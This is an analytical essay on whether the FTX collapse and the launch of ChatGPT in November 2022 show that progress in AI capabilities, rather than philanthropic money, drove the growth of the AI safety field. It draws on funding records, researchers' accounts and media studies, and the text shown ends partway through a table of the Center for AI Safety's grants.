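# The FTX collapse and the launch of ChatGPT as a natural experiment in what made AI safety grow

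## What happened in November 2022, and why it looks like an experiment

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its failure ended the Future Fund, a large new source of grants for the field. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that let anyone with a web browser see what current AI systems could do. The field kept growing through 2023. Some people have since taken this sequence as evidence about what makes the field grow, particularly about whether money matters less than progress in AI.

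### The field and its donors

In 2022, a few hundred people worked full-time on AI safety, by the usual estimates. Some worked on safety teams at AI companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which paid their salaries. Others worked at universities or at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research. Some lived on short-term personal grants while they learned the subject.

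Outside the companies, most of this work depended on very few philanthropists. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder (since renamed Coefficient Giving), mainly gave away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was another regular donor.

AI safety had few donors largely because the argument for giving to it came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their money or time. Its members compare causes by asking how big a problem is, how much an extra donation would help, and how many others already work on it. A possible catastrophe from AI ranked high on the last criterion because governments and ordinary foundations funded little work on it. A cause chosen for that reason will have few donors, at least for a while. The movement also supplied many of the field's early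 staff, so money, advice and recruits often reached an organisation through the same circle of people.

One way effective altruists raised the money was "earning to give", which meant taking a lucrative job in order to donate the income. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, became its best-known practitioner. Gizmodo repeated his description of effective altruism as a way to "get filthy rich, for charity's sake".

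### The Future Fund and the failure of FTX

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as the part of Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation that paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects. In its launch announcement, the fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Safe AI development was one of several areas of interest, along with catastrophic biological risk, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. Nick Beckstead ran the fund, and Will MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, was on its small team. The first open call lasted about three weeks and drew roughly 1,700 applications.

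Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money. The other major contributors named in the announcement, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, were his colleagues at FTX and at Alameda Research, the trading firm he had also founded. All four owed their wealth to the same two businesses, so having four donors did not diversify the fund.

FTX ran a cryptocurrency exchange and held its customers' deposits. Bankman-Fried promised customers that their deposits were safe and separate from the company's own assets. In fact, he moved billions of dollars of those deposits to Alameda and spent the money on investments, political donations and real estate (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, 2024).

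Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022. In early November, the news site CoinDesk reported that FTX's own digital token made up a large part of Alameda's balance sheet, which raised the question of what the rest of the group was worth. Customers rushed to withdraw $6 billion in 72 hours, according to DW's *Crypto exchange giant FTX collapses, CEO resigns* (2022). Binance, the largest exchange, agreed to buy FTX but backed out after looking at its books.

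The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday, 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their public letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, MacAskill and three colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business funding them. They also expected the fund to default on many grants it had already committed. The collapse therefore hurt future applicants and also people who had made plans around promised money that now looked unlikely to arrive.

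On Friday, 11 November, FTX and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy, and Bankman-Fried resigned. *FTX starts bankruptcy proceedings and Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO* (Axios, 2022) reported that the filing covered 134 entities. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, a judge then sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2026. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Associated Press, 2026) put the shortfall for customers, investors and lenders at over $11 billion. The AI safety field's loss is a separate and much smaller figure.

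### ChatGPT

Nineteen days after the filing, OpenAI released ChatGPT free on the web. It was a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, which OpenAI had trained to hold a conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues and ranked alternative replies, and the company used those rankings to adjust the model's behaviour. In its release post, OpenAI (2022) called the launch a research preview and warned that the system sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but wrong answers.

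According to the same post, OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, using much the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions. The underlying capability was therefore most of a year old by November, and the launch on 30 November mainly changed how many people knew about it. Researchers who already worked with such models probably learned much less from the launch than students, journalists or legislators did.

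OpenAI's own staff did not expect the reaction. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. Others ran a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president then announced on Twitter that it had reached a million within five days. *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), from the think tank ITIF, reproduces an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS of 57 million users by the end of December. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports their estimate of 100 million monthly users in January. TikTok had needed about nine months from its global launch to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years. The UBS estimates are rough because they relied on a web analytics firm's data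 rather than OpenAI's own records, but the launch would still look extraordinary unless they were badly wrong.

### What a natural experiment is

In an ordinary experiment, a researcher decides who receives a treatment. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. Other researchers use the term only when the division is as good as random, so that the groups differ in no important way except the exposure.

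The textbook natural experiment comes from London in 1854. The physician John Snow believed that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the bodies of earlier patients, often in water fouled by sewage. Two companies piped water from the Thames into the south of the city. The Lambeth Company had recently moved its intake upriver to Thames Ditton, out of reach of London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still drew from the river at Battersea. Because water companies had once competed street by street, both companies' pipes ran down the same roads, and neighbouring houses often had different suppliers. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*, Snow (1856) estimated that 300,000 people, rich and poor, lived in the area that both companies supplied.

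He then traced the water supply of the houses where people had died. Residents' answers did not satisfy him, so he looked for other evidence, such as receipts for the water rate, and tested the water for salt. That summer the Southwark and Vauxhall water held nearly forty grains of salt a gallon, compared with about one in the Lambeth water.

| First four weeks of the 1854 epidemic | Southwark and Vauxhall | Lambeth |
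|---|---|---|
| Estimated population supplied | 266,516 | 173,748 |
| Cholera deaths | 286 | 14 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 107 | 8 |

The two companies' pipes were mixed, so it is hard to attribute a death rate thirteen times as high to differences in how their customers lived, such as Southwark and Vauxhall serving poorer or more crowded streets. Many households did not even know which company they used, as *The role of natural experiments in hepatology research* points out, so they can hardly have chosen it with cholera in mind.

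Snow also used evidence from the 1849 epidemic, before the Lambeth Company moved its intake. The districts that Lambeth partly supplied suffered slightly more in that epidemic than those supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall alone. Lambeth's advantage appeared only after the move. It shrank as the 1854 epidemic went on, to about five to one in the last ten weeks, but it held in every district that both companies served.

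### Why November 2022 invites the same reasoning

The FTX collapse and the launch of ChatGPT resemble an experiment because nobody timed either event to suit AI safety, and very few people in the field could have prepared for them. FTX failed because of a fraud and a run on its deposits, neither of which had anything to do with whether AI safety research was going well. OpenAI released ChatGPT for its own reasons and misjudged how the public would respond. This timing is useful because a field's funding normally rises when its prospects improve, and an observer can't easily tell which came first.

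If money drove the growth of AI safety, the sudden loss of a major funder should have slowed it. If visible progress in AI drove it, the most visible demonstration yet should have sped it up. AI safety kept growing after both events, so on this reasoning, progress in AI seems to be the stronger cause.

Snow, however, could compare neighbours who drank the two kinds of water during the same weeks. AI safety is a single field that received both shocks in the same month, so there is no second AI safety field that lost the Future Fund without the launch of ChatGPT. The closest substitutes are fields such as biosecurity, which the fund also supported and which had no equivalent of ChatGPT. Those fields differ from AI safety in many other ways, whereas Snow's neighbouring houses were mostly alike apart from their water.

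Each shock changed more than one thing. FTX's failure took away money and embarrassed effective altruism, the movement from which the field drew many of its people. ChatGPT may have alarmed some people into working on safety, and it also gave researchers a widely available system to study and legislators a reason to ask for advice.

### The question

Anyone with the records can in principle determine by counting whether the AI safety field grew after November 2022, though the answer depends somewhat on what they count (people, organisations, grants, papers) and where they draw the field's boundary. Explaining why it grew also requires some idea of how 2023 would have gone if FTX had stayed solvent, if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT to itself, or both, which counts of the actual field can't provide on their own.

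In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a safety nonprofit hires a researcher in mid-2023. She applied because ChatGPT had startled her, Open Philanthropy pays her salary, and the nonprofit had planned the post in 2021. She adds one to the 2023 headcount, but different people would attribute her hiring to ChatGPT, the funding, or the earlier plan.

Some argue that AI safety grows mainly because progress in AI capabilities persuades people that the problem is real, and that money matters less. Others argue that money still drove growth in 2023, since other donors kept giving after the Future Fund was gone. A third view is that the field was already growing before November 2022, and much of what followed would have happened without either shock. One coincidence of two shocks in a single field may not be enough to distinguish these explanations.

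## The view that capability progress mattered more than money

Written out in steps, the case for progress in AI over money runs like this:

1. A major funder of AI safety vanished in November 2022.
2. In the same month, ChatGPT showed a mass audience what AI could do.
3. The field kept growing.
4. If money had been the main cause of growth, losing that funder would have slowed the field down.
5. Progress in AI therefore did more for the field's growth than money did.

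The first three steps are fairly easy to support. For the first, a December 2022 newsletter article, *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, reported that the collapse threatened the funding of some AI safety teams. ChatGPT's user numbers support the second. For the third, McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, which assumes that no other money replaced the Future Fund's.

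Several observers of the field in these years come close to concluding that capability progress mattered more than money. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, published in The Atlantic, Wong (2025) wrote that "the doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, "went mainstream practically overnight" in 2022. He credits ChatGPT, which he says moved the fear of a computer takeover from films into sober public discussion. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data-based history of the field, states that "governance exploded after ChatGPT", referring to work on laws, standards and institutions for AI. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched, recalls in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that people in AI long expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most mental work as well as a person) to be many decades away, and says that most now expect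 it within 20 years.

Wong describes publicity, Toner describes expectations, and the *Genealogy* passage covers one branch of the work. All of this could be true even if money mattered more to the size of the field. To conclude that capability progress mattered more, a defender of the view also has to claim that something other than money was in short supply.

Suppose safety organisations can pay for 50 new posts in a year but find only 30 suitable applicants, so they hire 30. Then a donor fails, leaving enough money for 40 posts, and a startling product raises the number of suitable applicants to 60. The organisations now hire 40. Hiring has risen by a third because of the product, even though the budget has shrunk. But 20 suitable applicants still have no post, so any further growth that year depends on money. The view is therefore more plausible as a claim about what held the field back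 in 2022 than as a general rule about what makes fields grow.

### Four routes from a product to a larger field

Capability progress can expand AI safety most directly by persuading people to work on it. Someone may accept that a machine much more capable than people would be dangerous, yet do nothing because she expects it to be a century away. A program that writes passable essays is evidence that it will arrive sooner than she thought. She reads more, changes her research topic or applies for a safety job, and if somebody will pay her, she joins the field. The same program may give people who are new to the question their first reason to think about it.

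A release also gives researchers a system to study. Much early safety work concerned machines that nobody had built. Once a chatbot is on the web, a student can look for ways around its restrictions and record how it fails, without special hardware. One writer describes this effect in the forum post *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, finding it "a lot easier" to think concretely about the problem and pick out the bottlenecks.

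People with inside access had this advantage earlier. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, was already trying to make AI-written text detectable in the summer of 2022. In *Should GPT exist?*, he recalls that the rest of the world "suddenly noticed" the problem in December. The field as a whole also seems to have moved towards studying real systems. In the data behind *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of the field's recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. That is consistent with this route, but the fall spans far too many years to attribute to one launch.

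Firms need more safety staff once the public is using their products. A harmful answer can end up in the newspapers, so a firm pays people to find faults before its users do, and rivals that rush out their own chatbots need similar staff. How much this adds to AI safety depends on what counts as safety work. According to the same history, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's rankings that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, used to count as a safety topic and has since become standard practice. A headcount that included everyone who now works on it would show enormous growth, much of it unrelated to preventing catastrophes. Competition can also work against safety, because a firm in a hurry has a reason to cut its testing short.

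The fourth route is through governments. Ministers get questions about a product that voters use, find that few of their officials understand it, and call in specialists. If the concern lasts, they set up units with permanent posts. This takes longer than persuading an individual. Someone outside government usually has to tell ministers that there is a problem, so this route partly depends on experts having changed their minds first.

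### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued an open letter dated 22 March. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed it.

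The letter set the limit at GPT-4 and objected to how labs were behaving, saying that in "recent months" they had become "locked in an out-of-control race". The Future of Life Institute also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and replied that the point had arrived.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, provides the best evidence for the capability view of any signatory. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on losing control of advanced AI, and had followed its argument "intellectually", but it did not change his work. Bengio explains in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, which made the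 danger seem remote.

When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected, mainly by its command of language and how it could usually appear to reason. GPT-4 then showed clear progress on deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which he had spent years trying to build into neural networks. He suspected that OpenAI had achieved this largely with more computing power and data, without a new design. He revised his estimate for the arrival of human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

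Bengio told much the same story elsewhere. He told Time that his first reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", and when WNYC Studios asked what had motivated the letter, he named ChatGPT and then GPT-4. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He was already an established scientist with the backing of Mila, the research institute he founded, so his change of mind did not depend on money from safety donors. His account is a recollection, and he warns in the essay that his own thinking is probably subject to cognitive biases. Still, the details are specific and the order of events makes sense, because he already knew the argument in 2019 but lacked a reason to think it urgent.

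Other signatories had less uniform motives. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT course paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports why early signatories signed. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 of the contributors. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not agree with the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line".

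They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Many worried about the speed of competition between companies, and about misinformation, fraud and job losses. James Koppel, a software researcher whose main concern was existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something close to it), would have gone to great lengths to convince even one person to take AI risks more seriously. The sample is small and includes only people who agreed to talk, but it is enough to show that not all of the thousand signatories had been converted to the central worry of AI safety. Recent AI products had alarmed these people, and much of their alarm was about harms that other fields already studied.

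### Hinton's reasons for leaving Google

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, announced his departure from Google in early May 2023. In an MIT Technology Review interview quoted by Fortune, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had worked on neural networks for about 50 years, and said that for 49 of them he had believed brains were better.

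Asked what had changed, Hinton named PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he says in Lazarus (2023), *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes a second turning point, when he realised that neural networks share what they learn far better than humans do. Copies of a network can each study different material and share the results almost at once, while people have to explain things to each other sentence by sentence. This point applies to digital computers in general, and Hinton could have made it without any new product.

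Hinton's account does include GPT-4, which he said "eclipses" a person in general knowledge and could already do simple reasoning, according to another Fortune report from that week. He described ChatGPT mostly as a commercial event. He told Lazarus that Google had long had chatbots and had behaved responsibly by not releasing them, but that it had "no choice" once OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft.

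Hinton gave different reasons for resigning. He said he was 75 and found technical work harder, that his praise for Google would be more credible from outside, and that anyone employed by an organisation censors himself to some extent. His case supports the claim that better AI persuades experts, but it gives much less support to the claim that ChatGPT persuaded them, because a system the public couldn't use had already shaken him.

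### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

On 30 May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, include Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The center kept the statement short enough that people with different concerns could sign it. The statement mentions no particular AI system and gives no reasons, so a signature alone doesn't show why someone signed.

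David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge who had helped to push for the statement, told PBS that people used to mock him for worrying about extinction. PBS reported his remark in the context of a decade of machine-learning advances that had exceeded many people's expectations. On that account, circumstances changed over years, although the mockery may have stopped rather suddenly.

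Politicians responded quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* records that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction from AI a few months earlier, but by the time of the newsletter, the Biden administration's new research plan called for work on existential risk from AGI. The center had an interest in presenting its own statement as influential, but what both governments said is on the public record.

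Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It covered a class of general-purpose systems and did not single out ChatGPT. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and employs its own researchers.

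ChatGPT thus led to Bletchley through other people. Sunak had met the heads of AI companies in the week before the statement, and his public reply in May was to scientists. ChatGPT probably made it easier for the executives and scientists to get a hearing. Mannie (2023), a Global News journalist, described the launch, the letter and the extinction warnings as one six-month sequence, and noted that a year earlier most people had never heard of a large language model.

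### What the press printed

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, measured how coverage changed. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. Software labelled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. For a closer reading, two annotators coded 200 sentences with danger-related language from each period.

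| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month, average | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Sampled danger sentences in which AI is the source of danger (each annotator) | 35%, 31% | 64%, 67.5% |
| Sampled danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI (each annotator) | 13%, 16% | 28%, 30.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the rise in coverage as tenfold, but the monthly averages put it at a little over sixfold. Based on those averages, articles with danger-related language rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If their share of coverage had stayed at its earlier 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 a month, so most of the increase came from the press writing more about AI in general. The tone also darkened, partly because of fraud and exam cheating and partly because of vaguer fears.

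Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused these changes. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the rise. The later period also runs to 31 May 2023, so it includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the first day of coverage of the extinction statement. Warnings increased during those months partly because famous scientists were issuing them.

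The Swedish press gives some idea of which risks people were discussing. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces on AI published between 2000 and October 2023. Three readers sorted the 74 pieces that were really about AI by the kind of risk central to the argument. Thirty-one dealt with short-term risks such as biased facial recognition, 11 with long-term or existential risks, and 32 with no risk in particular. Short-term pieces increased most after ChatGPT launched, while long-term pieces rose modestly.

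Academics wrote or co-wrote 10 of the 11 long-term pieces, and politicians wrote none. Four came from one mathematician. One prolific author can skew a sample this small, and Sweden may not resemble the United States or Britain. But if the pattern holds more widely, ChatGPT increased attention to AI much more than attention to the dangers that AI safety was set up to prevent. The larger debate could still help the field by bringing in newcomers who later turned to those dangers. The two studies measure only what newspapers printed, though, and didn't track what readers did next.

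### Older systems and new money

The evidence from 2023 supports a version of the capability view that does not depend much on ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Hinton cited a model from April 2022, and Aaronson was working on safety problems in OpenAI's models that summer. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile account of what it calls a year of AI panic, begins in June 2022, when a Google engineer claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. The model underlying ChatGPT was also months old at the launch, so some people who follow AI closely would probably have changed their minds without the launch.

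That makes it hard to use November 2022 as an experiment. If steady progress in AI was the cause, the treatment began well before FTX failed and has no clear starting date. The public launch of ChatGPT does have a clear date, but treating it as the cause relies on people like Bengio, who named ChatGPT, and leaves out people like Hinton, who mostly didn't. A defender of the experiment could answer that progress convinced the experts and ChatGPT gave them an audience. The sequence of events fits that answer quite well, but it would make the launch a condition for the field's growth rather than the main cause.

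The effect of money is harder to separate from that of capability progress, because a company that hires testers for its chatbot, or a government that opens an institute, has to pay for the new posts. That spending may well be a consequence of ChatGPT, in which case capability was the earlier cause and money was the means. The same may be true of governance, where *Genealogy* reports that funding and work both rose after ChatGPT.

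The view is more plausible if it concerns only philanthropic money, such as the Future Fund's. Capability progress could then increase company payrolls and public budgets while donors mattered less than before. But persuading experts in 2023 still relied on nonprofits with paid staff. Struckman and Kupiec describe how the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers before it published the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had received money from the Future Fund.

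## The view that money still did the work

Someone who thinks money made AI safety grow can accept most of the capability view's account of 2023 and reject only the conclusion that others draw from the Future Fund's collapse. On her account, grants from 2021 and 2022 paid for much of the work of 2023, and alarmed newcomers found organisations to join because donors had already funded them. The collapse removed only one funder, and the largest one kept giving.

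If she is right about the remaining funders, growth in 2023 does little to show that losing the Future Fund did no harm. Suppose safety organisations hired 120 people that year but would have hired 200 if the fund had still been giving. The loss would have prevented 80 hires, but an observer who saw only the 120 new staff could conclude that it did no harm.

### Old grants and new work

A grant usually pays for a period of work, so a donor's failure can take a while to show. Suppose a donor makes grants evenly through 2022, pays each in full at the start, and fails in December. One-year grants would run out at different points in 2023. Two-year grants would not start running out until January 2024, so data that stop at the end of 2023 would show no damage.

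Real grants vary more than that. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch an academic center under Stuart Russell. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $732,631 towards one winter round of MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

New organisations also need time to start up. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical training in government offices and think tanks and covers their salaries. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. A document describing the programme existed by August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. By October 2023, the Senate majority leader's three main allies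 on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The placements last one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, so money from 2022 could still have been paying for work in 2024.

This delay gave the Future Fund's own grantees much less protection. Many were still waiting for promised money when the fund failed. Those who had already been paid risked a clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate recovers payments the company made before it failed. Both groups could be in trouble as early as November 2022. The delay mostly protected organisations funded by other donors, whose grants FTX's failure had not affected.

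### Somewhere for newcomers to go

Hardly any university had a department of AI safety in early 2023, so a student alarmed by ChatGPT could not simply apply to one. She needed a course, a supervisor for her first project, and eventually a salary. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's scholarly history of the field's donors, describes how philanthropists paid for most of this. They funded online courses, research forums, fellowships, conferences and training programmes, often backing people with no conventional credentials because the field had none to offer. Open Philanthropy's grants for the field came to about $330 million by 2023.

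Campos and Schiff argue that this spending prepared the field to respond when the public noticed AI. They also report that newcomers and newly interested politicians put heavy demands on a small number of experts. An organisation can't quickly produce supervisors with five years' experience, so the number of newcomers the field could train in 2023 depended partly on how many people donors had supported around 2018.

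Governments also lacked staff who understood AI. Supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy's network both told Politico that the network had grown largely because Washington had so few of them. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said he would prefer permanent government experts and hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. Politico also reported that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated the British government's work on regulating advanced AI. The British state paid for its AI Safety Institute, but the institute was recruiting from a group of specialists whose early work donors had often supported.

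The donors can take only some of the credit for what happened in Washington. Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy both pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for technical fellows in Congress. Without Horizon, some of those offices would probably have found another fellow, though perhaps one less interested in catastrophic risk. The senators were also writing AI bills in 2023 largely because the subject had become urgent, and the same fellows would have had less to do in a year without ChatGPT.

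Some organisations also appeared very quickly. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several well-funded groups had opened "in recent months", most of them with links to effective altruism. If a think tank can open within months of an opportunity, the field did not need every organisation in place beforehand. But the new groups drew on donors such as Moskovitz, who had cared about the subject for years. Such quick growth required a rich donor who was already convinced, and the field still had a few such donors in late 2022.

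### Critics who credit the money

Some of the people who most emphasize the donors' role dislike the result. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, started studying the field in 2022 because Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to give a small, close-knit community much more influence. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which she co-wrote, argues that the Future Fund's money helped push the community's ideas into the mainstream that year. The paper describes a community that sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, each of which draws people into the others.

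The paper came out after the fund had failed, and Ahmed and her colleagues observe that the community was "still going strong". In Hendrix's podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed recalls asking her co-authors in 2022 why their research would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. She says they "saw that the opposite happened".

This supports the money view less than it might appear to. A community with its own forums, advisers and jobs can outlive one of its donors, and earlier donors had paid for much of this. But Bankman-Fried's money first caught Ahmed's attention, and the community grew without it. Her account makes most sense if a decade of steadier giving mattered more than the Future Fund's nine months.

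Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, puts more weight on recruitment. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she accuses the movement's leaders of using global poverty to attract people and then steering them towards AI risk, which she says had been the real priority from the start. She quotes forum posts from 2011 onwards, including one in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the movement's other causes were important only for bringing people to "the actual plot". She also cites a 2018 post by the Centre for Effective Altruism that set out a "funnel" from casual audience to leadership. The centre wrote that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone along one stage.

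Her quotations show that paid organisations were recruiting for this cause long before 2022, and that some influential members wanted to keep AI out of their public material. They don't show that marketing, rather than the arguments, changed recruits' minds. A movement survey showing that members shifted from poverty to AI over time is consistent with either explanation. The funnel also doesn't easily explain people like Bengio, who was already an established scientist when he took up the subject after trying ChatGPT.

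Politico made the more specific charge that Open Philanthropy's fellows and grantees were pushing Washington towards long-term risks and away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Its clearest example is RAND, a large think tank that received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. In September, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate subpanel, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony like his had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But in April Alstott was already circulating a detailed plan to license advanced AI, so he had probably formed his views before RAND could spend much of the grant. RAND said the money did not affect its recommendations. Horizon said it did not screen fellows for their beliefs or direct them to particular offices, and the senators' offices said the senators made the decisions.

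The accusation has since become a political slogan. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2025) quotes Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objecting that the organisations are far from a single machine. Weiss-Blatt's own map of them contains hundreds of separate entities, including university labs and blogs. Donors can help a field grow without directing it, so the money view could be right even if Sacks's version is wrong.

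### Field-builders who want more of it

People who give or raise money for AI safety also think money mattered, though they are proud of what it bought. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversees AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, writes in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips, and policies that commit AI companies to safety measures. He allows that public argument may be necessary, but thinks it is a small part of the work. If he is right, a year of news coverage could not have produced these results without people who had been paid to work on them since well before 2023.

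The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals, many of whom are trying to enter the field. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, a post from inside the fund, estimates that ten person-years of research and career changes cost roughly $1 million. McAleese's estimate of the field's size rose by about 700 full-time equivalents between 2022 and 2025. At $100,000 per person-year, that growth would cost $70 million a year, and staff at AI companies cost far more per person. Someone had to provide the money, although companies and governments could have provided a good part of it.

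Many field-builders say AI safety still had too little money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023 was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. It also says it can typically point outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal projects funded by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. If so, good projects lacked money even after the field had grown a great deal. The climate comparison is less informative because it does not show how much an AI safety organisation could usefully spend.

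Not every insider agrees. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* quotes Marcus Abramovitch, another donor, who doubted that many organisations working on existential risk were "fundamentally constrained on dollars" and thought several could spend less with about the same results. The post still argues that some promising areas remained poorly funded. Both could be true, since a well-known institute may have ample reserves while a researcher in an unfashionable area can't get a first grant.

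The critics and the field-builders agree on little else, but both think money made AI safety grow. Their agreement is less convincing because neither group has a reason to doubt the claim. Critics who can trace a worry to a billionaire have less need to answer it, and fundraisers have an interest in showing that grants get results. Both groups also rely on largely the same grants as evidence.

### The Center for AI Safety

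The Center for AI Safety, founded in 2022, was behind the extinction statement of May 2023. It took money from both the failed funder and the surviving one, and its finances over the year after its founding show how hard it is to say what a particular grant achieved.

| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX transfers money to the center | At least $6.5 million |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy awards general support | $5,160,000 |
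| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy awards general support | $4,025,729 |
| 30 May 2023 | The center publishes the extinction statement | |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy awards an exit grant | $1,866,559 |
| 25 October 2023 | FTX's estate asks a court for a subpoena to the center | |

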